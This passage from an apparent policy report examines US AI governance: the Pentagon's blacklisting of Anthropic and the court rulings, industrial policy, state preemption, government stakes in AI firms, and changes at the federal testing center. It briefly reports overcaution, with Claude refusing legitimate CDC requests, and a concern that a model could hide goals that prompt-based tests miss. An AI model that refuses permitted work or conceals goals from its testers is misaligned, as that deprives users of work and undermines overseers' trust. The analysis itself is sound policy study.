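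Public power plants and hospitals were 20% more likely than private ones to commit high-priority violations of the Clean Air Act, according to the researchers' summary for LSE. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations on average than private ones and were 29% more likely to break monitoring rules.

The difference in how public and private violators are punished depends on the penalty. Public power plants and hospitals that violated the air law were 20% less likely than private violators to be fined, but only 1% less likely to receive any punitive sanction. Public water utilities were 3% less likely to face formal enforcement. Regulators therefore seem to spare public owners mainly from fines. That can be sensible, because a fine on a public hospital may leave less money for patient care. But if public managers expect to avoid fines, they have less reason to comply.

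Konisky and Teodoro attribute the pattern to politics. Penalizing another government body hurts a regulator politically, and the body can appeal to elected officials for help. A city that wants to comply may have to raise taxes or water rates, which voters dislike. Konisky warned against treating the results as a simple argument for privatization, which can bring problems such as weaker accountability.

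The study is relevant to public stakes in AI companies, but it covers only facilities that governments owned outright, so it doesn't show how much more lenient regulators would be if the government held a small stake. A regulator may also hesitate to penalize a company that only sells to the government if another agency depends on it. But while a city can't easily stop owning its waterworks, an agency can sometimes change suppliers.

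### Why cause is hard to establish

Governments often split an agency just after a disaster, and disasters are rare. Suppose an industry has a 1-in-30 chance of a catastrophe each year and a split does nothing to reduce it. The industry would still have a 71% chance of avoiding another catastrophe for ten years, so most ineffective splits would appear to have worked. Officials and companies also tend to be more careful after a disaster, whatever the agency's structure.

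Comparing many agencies at the same moment avoids that problem but introduces another, because Congress does not assign mandates at random. It may combine tasks where an industry is unusually complex or politically contested, and such industries are harder to regulate under any structure. Suppose overseeing such an industry lowers an agency's score by 20 points, and 60% of mixed regulators oversee one, compared with 15% of other agencies. Mixed regulators would then score 9 points lower on average, the gap Carrigan found, even if combining tasks did no harm.

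Carrigan considers whether poor performance leads to reorganization, rather than the reverse. He argues that breaking up failing mixed regulators would remove them from the mixed group, making the remaining ones look better and the gap smaller. That is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't address the possibility that mixed regulators had harder jobs from the beginning. His adjustment for departments helps only partly, because one department can contain both hard and easy jobs.

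Better evidence would come from reorganizations that were not prompted by an accident, such as Norway's in 2004 or the American merger of 2026. Researchers could follow the same platforms and inspectors before and after the change and see whether inspectors reported fewer violations or managers overruled them more often. The American case will still be hard to interpret, because staff cuts, rapid leasing and looser Arctic rules could each also explain a drop in reported violations after 2026.

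## Does being a customer strengthen oversight? The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government that buys AI can demand safer products, but it can also attack safety limits that get in its way. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the best-documented test so far of which a government will do. It is a single, unusually bitter case, but court records show much of the Pentagon's reasoning.

### What the Pentagon bought

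In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to help it use AI agents in national security work. Each company received a contract worth up to $200 million, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). The Pentagon did not specify which missions the program would support. It chose xAI even though the company's chatbot, Grok, was under scrutiny at the time for antisemitic comments.

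Defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. A Pentagon security agency vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new Claude model before using it, by giving it prompts that resemble real tasks and comparing its behavior with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

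Buying Claude therefore gave the government some oversight without a new law. But testing whether a model suits military work may reveal little about the dangers it poses to people outside the military.

Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. Both prohibitions were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or block forbidden uses by technical means.

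### "Any lawful use"

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow every lawful use. The Pentagon's January strategy extended this demand to all its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger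 to national security or as essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, as Croxton notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026).

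This threat was much larger than the purchase. The two-year award from 2025 was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans would cut its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars, at least 20 times as much. That estimate comes from an interested party, but the Pentagon's leverage clearly came less from its own spending than from its power to frighten other customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions. A government could use the same power to demand better safety testing, but in this case the government used it to make a supplier give up two limits.

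### The Pentagon's case

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argues that no private company should set the military's rules, as Toh and Mullins report. Voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as they can a president. If every supplier set its own limits, what a unit could do might depend on whose model it used.

Michael also told the court that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. But even this role could matter in an emergency, because a commander under attack may not have time for a phone call.

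His second argument is that a supplier able to alter its model is a risk in itself. In a four-page memo dated March 2, he warned that Anthropic might disable or change Claude during a war. But a copy of Claude running on Pentagon systems does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot access it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and instead raised a narrower concern, that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral and political judgments into a future version.

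This narrower concern is reasonable, since the Pentagon tests models with prompts, which can miss a hidden goal. But it applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. It said Anthropic differed from other suppliers in having lost the government's trust, and it cited the company's public criticism as one reason.

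A model could also fail the military without sabotage, by refusing a legitimate request. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The military has good reason to test for such refusals and to buy another model if it finds too many. But the risk of refusals doesn't explain why a contractor should stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military. The government's lawyers eventually conceded that no statute authorized that part of Hegseth's order.

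### Anthropic's case

Anthropic says it accepts that the military makes military decisions. It objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, officials might lawfully obtain many separate records and have a model combine them into profiles of millions of people. If the law has such gaps, a promise to follow it offers little protection. Anthropic also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

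Anthropic denies that its limits amounted to a veto. The Pentagon had contracts with three other developers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to one of them. Michael complained in his memo that Anthropic had questioned the use of its technology during active operations. He was referring to one executive's remark to a software supplier, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use.

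This defense is weaker if the military can't easily replace Claude, because Anthropic's refusal then comes close to a veto. The public also has no vote on a company's limits, and a future limit might protect the company's reputation more than anyone's safety. But someone has to protect Americans from surveillance that the Pentagon finds useful.

The two positions are partly compatible. The Pentagon could have insisted on its terms, Anthropic could have refused them, and the contract could have ended. The courts had to decide whether the government could go further and punish the company.

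### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two separate laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Reach | Sensitive Pentagon systems | Federal purchasing more broadly |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
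| First ruling | Suspended the designation on March 26 | Left the designation in force on April 8 |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by 2–1, September 25 |

In California, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. Her evidence included Hegseth's accusation of "arrogance" and Michael's claim in his memo that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

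She also found that Section 3252 did not apply to Anthropic. The section concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system, and openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. The law also required Hegseth to consider milder measures, and she found no sign that he had. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The government was likely to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

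The Washington court was more deferential. In April it had refused to suspend the second designation, weighing the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding a security risk, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Katsas took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

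The government says the two designations are distinct actions under different laws (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026). That explains part of the split between the courts, but not their disagreement about retaliation, since both cases concern the same officials in the same few weeks. Lin's account of the motive is more convincing, mainly because Michael kept seeking a deal with a company he had just called an unacceptable threat. The majority may still be right that judges should rarely second-guess a defense secretary about military technology.

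On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full appeals court. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings favoring the executive branch. If the September ruling stands, officials will be able to treat a supplier's openly stated safety limit as grounds for a security finding.

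### A divided customer

Other parts of the government wanted to keep working with Anthropic. News reports in April said the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's new model, Mythos. White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together on it. The Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude in May and July, and the Energy Department's top technology official said "everybody wants" it, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

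Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on September 2, just after appearing on stage with one of Anthropic's founders, that the company and the government were "in tune together". The next day Michael posted that Anthropic "is still a designated supply chain risk". The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman told FedScoop that the two statements contradicted each other.

Contractors had to act on these mixed signals. In early March the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the ban into defense contracts. Three weeks later Lin suspended the first designation and Hegseth's wider boycott, but the second designation remained. The appeals court delayed the effect of its September ruling, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Lawyers at Blank Rome nonetheless advised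 contractors to consider giving up Anthropic's products entirely, as Law360 reported in *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A cautious company might drop them even where the law allows their use.

These divisions also limit how much governments can improve safety through purchasing. A developer that loses one agency's business over a safety condition may find another agency eager to buy, unless the condition applies across the government.

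### Rivals and dependence

The Pentagon then made deals with other AI companies that appear to give it more control over how it uses their models, according to Toh and Mullins. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the reported "safety layer" in that agreement as "safety theater". He runs a competing company, and outsiders can't check his claim without the full contract.

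If one company refuses the military's terms and a rival accepts them, the refusal changes who supplies the military but may not change what the military can do. Something similar happened in 2018, when Google left Project Maven, a program that uses AI to find targets, after thousands of Google employees protested. Palantir took over the work. A supplier's limit constrains the government only if the other leading suppliers also insist on it or Congress makes it law.

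Replacing a supplier can be slow. Claude was the first frontier model on the military's classified networks. In October 2026, Toh and Mullins wrote that the Pentagon was relying more on OpenAI but still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. They added that it was unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

Dependence on a few suppliers makes it harder for the Pentagon to reject a flawed model. It may also tempt the Pentagon to punish developers, since a customer who can't leave can still frighten a developer into removing a safety limit. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee military AI, starting with the data systems on which models depend. That would make it easier for the Pentagon to turn down an unsafe model, but also to do without any supplier that objected to surveillance, so they are right to treat democratic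 control as part of the problem to be solved.

### Neutrality after a blacklisting

Michael was negotiating the contract when he wrote the risk assessment that justified blacklisting Anthropic. Pentagon rules assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said his office had taken over the job for AI after a reorganization, but Lin found that nobody had amended the rules. An intelligence official might have reached the same conclusion, but would not have spent the previous three months arguing with the company over the contract's terms.

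Trump's February order also affected departments that now help to review frontier models. The Treasury stopped using Anthropic's products. The Department of Homeland Security, which contains the cybersecurity agency CISA, moved to block its staff from using them. Some offices in the Commerce Department, home of the US testing center, removed them. By the time Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June, reviewers in those departments knew that the president had publicly denounced the company. This doesn't prove that anyone judged the models unfairly, and Lutnick's friendly remarks suggest that the Pentagon's hostility did not spread everywhere.

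The dispute may also make developers less candid. Anthropic told the Pentagon where it thought its product would fail and explained its reasons in public, and the Pentagon then cited Anthropic's public statements as grounds for distrust. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of major AI companies said the government's actions would discourage professional debate about AI's risks. A safety regulator depends on people like them to report problems early. The GSA clause now requires suppliers to warn agencies about weakened safeguards, but a contract can't easily compel people to give frank, informal warnings before they are sure there is a problem.

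### Evidence that would settle the point

The full text of the four companies' contracts would show whether the Pentagon also used its leverage to demand stronger security, better testing or prompt reports of failures. The Pentagon's test records would be even more useful, because they could show whether its testers had ever delayed or rejected a model over a safety flaw, and whether the developer then fixed the version it sells to everyone else. Several such cases would be good evidence that a military customer can improve safety for the public, even if it also resists limits on its own conduct.

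To judge whether regulators are neutral, an outside auditor could compare how the testing center and the Commerce Department treated Anthropic and its rivals when their models had similar flaws. The effect on developers' candor would be harder to measure. Researchers could count the problems developers reported to the government before and after February 2026, but a drop could mean either that companies had become more guarded or that their models had improved. Confidential interviews with the companies' safety staff might help researchers determine which explanation was right.

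## Do industrial policy and public shareholding weaken the regulator?

The Pentagon's campaign against Anthropic was unusual because since 2025 most of the federal government has been helping AI companies build faster, sell abroad and avoid regulation. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, set out this program and described the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence".

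In the plan, the White House told agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. It also ordered a review of every Federal Trade Commission investigation begun under President Biden, to make sure none relied on a legal theory that would unduly burden AI innovation. The White House did support some safety work, such as asking the Pentagon's research agency to work with the US testing center on explaining and controlling what models do, but it favored research and testing over binding rules.

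### Permits, land and exports

On July 23, 2025, President Trump also signed an order on data centers, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). A project qualifies for help if its sponsor commits at least $500 million or it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. The commerce secretary was to arrange financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. If federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost, agencies presume that the aid alone does not trigger a federal environmental review. The Interior and Energy departments were to offer sites on federal land, and the Pentagon could lease out land on its bases.

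The order also directed the Environmental Protection Agency to help speed up permits by changing its rules on air, water and toxic substances. That gave a regulator a promotional job, much like the dual mandates Congress removed from the regulation of nuclear power and aviation.

The Commerce Department both promotes AI exports and regulates them. On April 1, 2026, it invited groups of companies to propose packages of American AI to sell abroad, including chips, models and applications. The packages it selects may get diplomatic backing, referrals for federal loans and priority review of their export licenses, according to Pillsbury. By July the department had received 78 proposals, as the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports. The Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, has more than $100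 billion of unused lending capacity, and the White House wants to use some of it to finance these packages, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*.

Priority review may only mean a faster answer. But Commerce will judge license applications for packages it has already chosen to promote, and officials would find it awkward to deny a license.

The government also promotes AI through research. The Action Plan called for automated laboratories and more computing power for academics. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to speed up science with AI. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025) lists it among several executive actions.

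### How a race changes the burden of proof

Suppose a safety rule would prevent 10 units of expected harm but cause 4 units of harm through delay. An official who compared the two would adopt the rule. Now suppose the official believes that losing the AI race would do the country 1,000 units of harm, and that the rule raises the chance of losing by one percentage point. That adds 10 units of expected harm, bringing the total caused by the rule to 14, so the official would reject it. If the rule raised the chance by only half a point, the total would be 9, and the official would adopt it.

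Nobody can estimate that chance to within half a percentage point, so neither supporters nor opponents of the rule can prove whether it would lose the country its lead. The decision therefore depends on which side has the burden of proof, and describing AI development as a race puts that burden on the supporters. In a December 2025 order on state laws, for example, Trump wrote that to win, American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

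The burden may also be permanent. Trump's aim for AI is to "achieve and maintain" dominance, and someone can always argue that a country needs a bigger lead. The Action Plan compares AI to the space race, but that race had a recognizable finish when astronauts reached the moon.

The best reply is that losing the lead would itself make people less safe. The White House argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. The Hill reported in 2025 that outside observers generally thought the administration was not exaggerating the race or the importance of winning it. American regulators also have the most power over American companies. If the commerce secretary sent a Chinese developer a letter like the one that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, it would achieve nothing. If the most capable models came from China, the US government would have much less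 chance to test them before release or to stop their spread.

That is a good reason to count any harm a rule does to the American lead as a drawback, but it doesn't justify assuming without evidence that the harm is large. A lead also helps safety only if the government is willing to give up some of it to be more cautious.

### Preempting the states

Promoters of AI have also tried to limit other regulators, above all the states. In 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* Trump then turned to executive power. His order of December 11, 2025, printed as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), used several kinds of pressure:

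- The attorney general had to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money.
- Other agencies had to consider giving grants only to states that agreed not to enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to look for ways to override state laws through their own powers.

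The White House was also to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state rules, except those on child safety and on states' own use of AI. Trump needed these measures because an executive order can't cancel a state law. Only the Constitution, an act of Congress, a treaty or a regulation that Congress has authorized can do that.

The first court case concerned a law Colorado had passed in 2024 to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the suit on April 24, 2026. This was the first time the department had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. One of its senior lawyers added that success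 in the AI race would depend on removing barriers to innovation.

Colorado agreed not to enforce its AI Act against xAI while the court considered whether to suspend the law, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On May 14, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement that mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system has influenced an important decision about them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. Federal pressure may have contributed to the change, but companies had criticized the original law for two years and the state had already delayed it.

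Other states kept pursuing AI laws. Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and some of the sponsors were Republicans, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The Illinois legislature voted almost unanimously to require developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor. As of June, the White House had not indicated that it had withheld money from any state. The order has therefore not stopped states from regulating frontier AI, though the number of bills doesn't show how many legislators weakened theirs to avoid a conflict with the federal government.

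By late November 2026 Congress had not passed a preemption law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override any conflicting parts of a law like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state laws.

A House draft from June would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, from the same sponsors, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the three areas that state laws on frontier AI mainly cover: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. But on November 19 one of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, called for the federal rules to be a minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive.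 Her version has better prospects from January, when Democrats take control of the House. Someone would still have to decide which state laws count as more protective, and a department that promotes AI would be a bad choice.

### Intel and the chip licenses

Trump has also made the government a shareholder in at least ten companies, according to Quartz. In August 2025 it took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, largely in return for grants that Congress had intended to give without asking for shares. The Commerce Department holds the stake but has no seat on Intel's board. Senator Bernie Sanders welcomed the deal, while Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, called it a step toward socialism. In May 2026 the government added stakes in quantum-computing companies.

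Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by July 2026, although other chip stocks had also done well, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. Trump pointed to the deal and said he "should be a stockbroker", according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*. His remark supports one part of the theory of divided attention, because a share price gives a president an easy measure of his own success.

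The clearest conflict between revenue and regulation involves chip exports to China. In August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold there, in return for export licenses. In December Trump said he would allow sales of a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, for a 25% share. The government requires these licenses to protect national security, but with a 25% share it would earn $2.5 billion by approving $10 billion of H200 sales.

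Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended chip sales to China as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected that taking a share of the revenue would encourage the government to grant licenses it should refuse. Critics also argued that the arrangement was illegal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids charging a fee for a license application. Lutnick may be right about the benefits of selling, but the government could get those benefits without taking a share of the revenue.

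### A stake in the AI companies

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested to Trump in early 2025 that AI companies should give the government shares. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government a 5% stake. Axios reported that OpenAI wanted other AI companies to give up similar stakes. The returns could go to the public, perhaps through Trump accounts, which are investment accounts for children. Trump said he liked the idea of making Americans partners in the industry. Quartz reported in June that Anthropic was not in talks about giving up shares.

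Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, warned that the government might become less willing to enforce safety rules "because doing so could reduce the value of its own investment". Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute also objected, on free-market grounds. Some investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or a way to win political favor. When the report came out, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely.

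The talks were at a very early stage in July. The government took its Intel stake under a law on chip subsidies, so a deal with AI companies would probably need a new act of Congress.

Sanders wants a much larger share. His bill, which Congress has not passed, would make the top AI companies pay a one-time tax of 50% in stock into a public fund. He argues that ownership would let the government block decisions that could harm Americans. David Sacks opposes the bill and fears that government ownership would give officials dangerous power over what people read and believe, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026).

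### What a delay would cost the owner

At a valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.6 billion. If a safety delay cut the company's value by a tenth, the public fund would lose $4.26 billion, about 426 times the testing center's yearly budget of $10 million. A short delay might reduce the value much less, and the center's staff would not lose their own money, but everyone could see the share price fall.

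A shareholder does have some reason to care about safety, because a disaster would hurt the company too. Suppose a flawed model might cause a disaster that would halve OpenAI's value and do $1 trillion of harm to everyone else, and a delay to fix the flaw would cost a tenth of the company's value. The fund gains from the delay only if the chance of disaster is above 20%. The country as a whole, counting both the company's losses and everyone else's, gains at any chance above about 6%. If the chance is 10%, the delay is worthwhile for the public even though the public's own fund would lose money.

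The size of the stake affects how much politicians would worry about such a loss. A 5% stake in OpenAI, divided among roughly 130 million American households, comes to about $330 each, so a 10% fall in its value would cost each household $33. Under Sanders's plan, the same fall would cost each household $330. A president could probably defend a $33 loss for the sake of safety, but might find a $330 loss harder to defend.

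The federal government already has a financial interest in the industry's success, since it collects 21% of corporate profits in tax. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, would tax AI companies instead of taking shares. A tax gives the government a reason to want the companies to profit, too, but no particular reason to favor OpenAI over a competitor. It also doesn't produce a daily figure for how much the government has gained or lost.

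### A fund that holds every lab

Supporters of public ownership could answer that a well-designed fund would remove most of the problem. It would hold non-voting shares in every leading lab and be run outside the department that regulates those labs.

Holding shares in every lab gives the government less reason to protect any one company, but more reason to resist rules that apply to all of them. Suppose the fund also owned 5% of Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in 2026. If a delay at OpenAI sent customers to Anthropic, and Anthropic gained half the value OpenAI lost, the fund would lose $2.13 billion instead of $4.26 billion. But a safety rule that cut both companies' values by a tenth would cost the fund about $9.1 billion. Investing across the whole economy could reduce the incentive to resist such rules, because the fund would then also bear some of the losses that AI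 caused to other businesses.

Giving up voting rights would at least partly answer Sacks's fear of government control, but it would also remove the power that Sanders wants to use for safety, and it would leave the financial interest unchanged. Separating the fund from the regulator would help more, because nobody would judge safety officials by the fund's returns. That makes the Commerce Department the wrong owner, since it already houses the testing center. The president would still oversee both the fund and the regulator, and might be reluctant to approve a delay just before the fund sent money to voters.

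No one has yet seen how an American regulator treats an AI lab that the government partly owns. The closest evidence is Konisky and Teodoro's finding that regulators fine publicly owned power plants and hospitals less often than private ones. A 50% voting stake in a lab would resemble those cases more than a 5% non-voting stake would.

### Officials' own shares

Federal law treats officials' private investments more strictly than the government's. It is a crime for an executive branch employee to work on a matter that would directly affect their own finances, unless an exemption or a waiver applies. Small holdings of publicly traded stock are exempt, and the White House gave Sacks waivers in 2025. Senior officials must also report most stock trades within 45 days. The criminal ban doesn't apply to the president or vice president. It also doesn't apply to shares that belong to the government,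 so an official can lead the safety review of a company that the government partly owns.

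## Which role prevails in Washington? Model testing and release control, 2023 to 2026

The White House spent 2025 removing rules that it thought would slow AI companies down. In 2026 it also began deciding when the public could use those companies' strongest models. The Commerce Department's existing unit for testing such models had little influence over these decisions.

### From safety institute to innovation center

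The US testing center began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023, the same week President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The institute would lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, particularly by evaluating the most advanced models, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023). Its 2024 strategy was based on the principle that beneficial AI depends on safety, according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*.

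Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for publishing results, and other frontier developers had not signed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it new duties, listed in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The table compares the two missions.

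| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Lead federal work on AI safety and trust | "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping AI systems secure |
| Risks to study | Emerging risks and known impacts | "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Industry | One of several outside partners | The center is industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research |
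| Other countries | Coordinate with allies' safety institutes | Assess adversaries' AI; resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad |

Lutnick's new mission gave the small center something close to a dual mandate to look for dangers in American models and defend their makers against foreign rules. It changed whose interests the center served more than what it tested for, since the center still had to test for some of the worst things a model could help people do.

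### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run the center. The White House removed him four days into the job, according to Transformer. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after realizing he had worked for Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon in court. The department said instead that it picked someone else while Burns was still in onboarding (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

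His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had been in office for only three weeks, became acting head. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the post was still vacant in November.

The public also learned less about the center's work. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements in early May for the center to test models from three more developers before release. By May 11 the department had taken its announcement off the web, Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). According to a secondhand summary, The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model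 evaluations* (2026), officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the center in June to stop publishing its assessments until the government had set up a new review process.

Despite the halt, the center and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint finding in July that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But the center reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, even though Trump's AI Action Plan had asked for that research. Representative Ro Khanna demanded an explanation in an August letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). A government that cared only about promotion would have wanted to publicize Chinese models' faults, so the halt looks more like a general preference for secrecy.

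Some Republicans also value the center. Senator Ted Budd argued in his *CAISI Letter* (2026) that more of its research would strengthen America's "AI competitive ecosystem". This argument supports safety tests as a way to promote American AI.

The second renaming came after Trump ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, Reuters reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the center. A White House official blamed the move on coordination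 problems with Commerce. The plan would take the three officials out of a department devoted to growth but bring them closer to the president's political staff.

The center has about $15 million for 2026, by Transformer's count, including its $10 million a year and half of a two-year federal loan. Britain's institute has almost six times that sum and more than three times the staff.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both companies listed vulnerabilities that the British institute had found but none from the American center. The center may have found some that nobody published. Transformer says the center's technical staff are widely thought to be among the best in Washington.

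### Executive Order 14409

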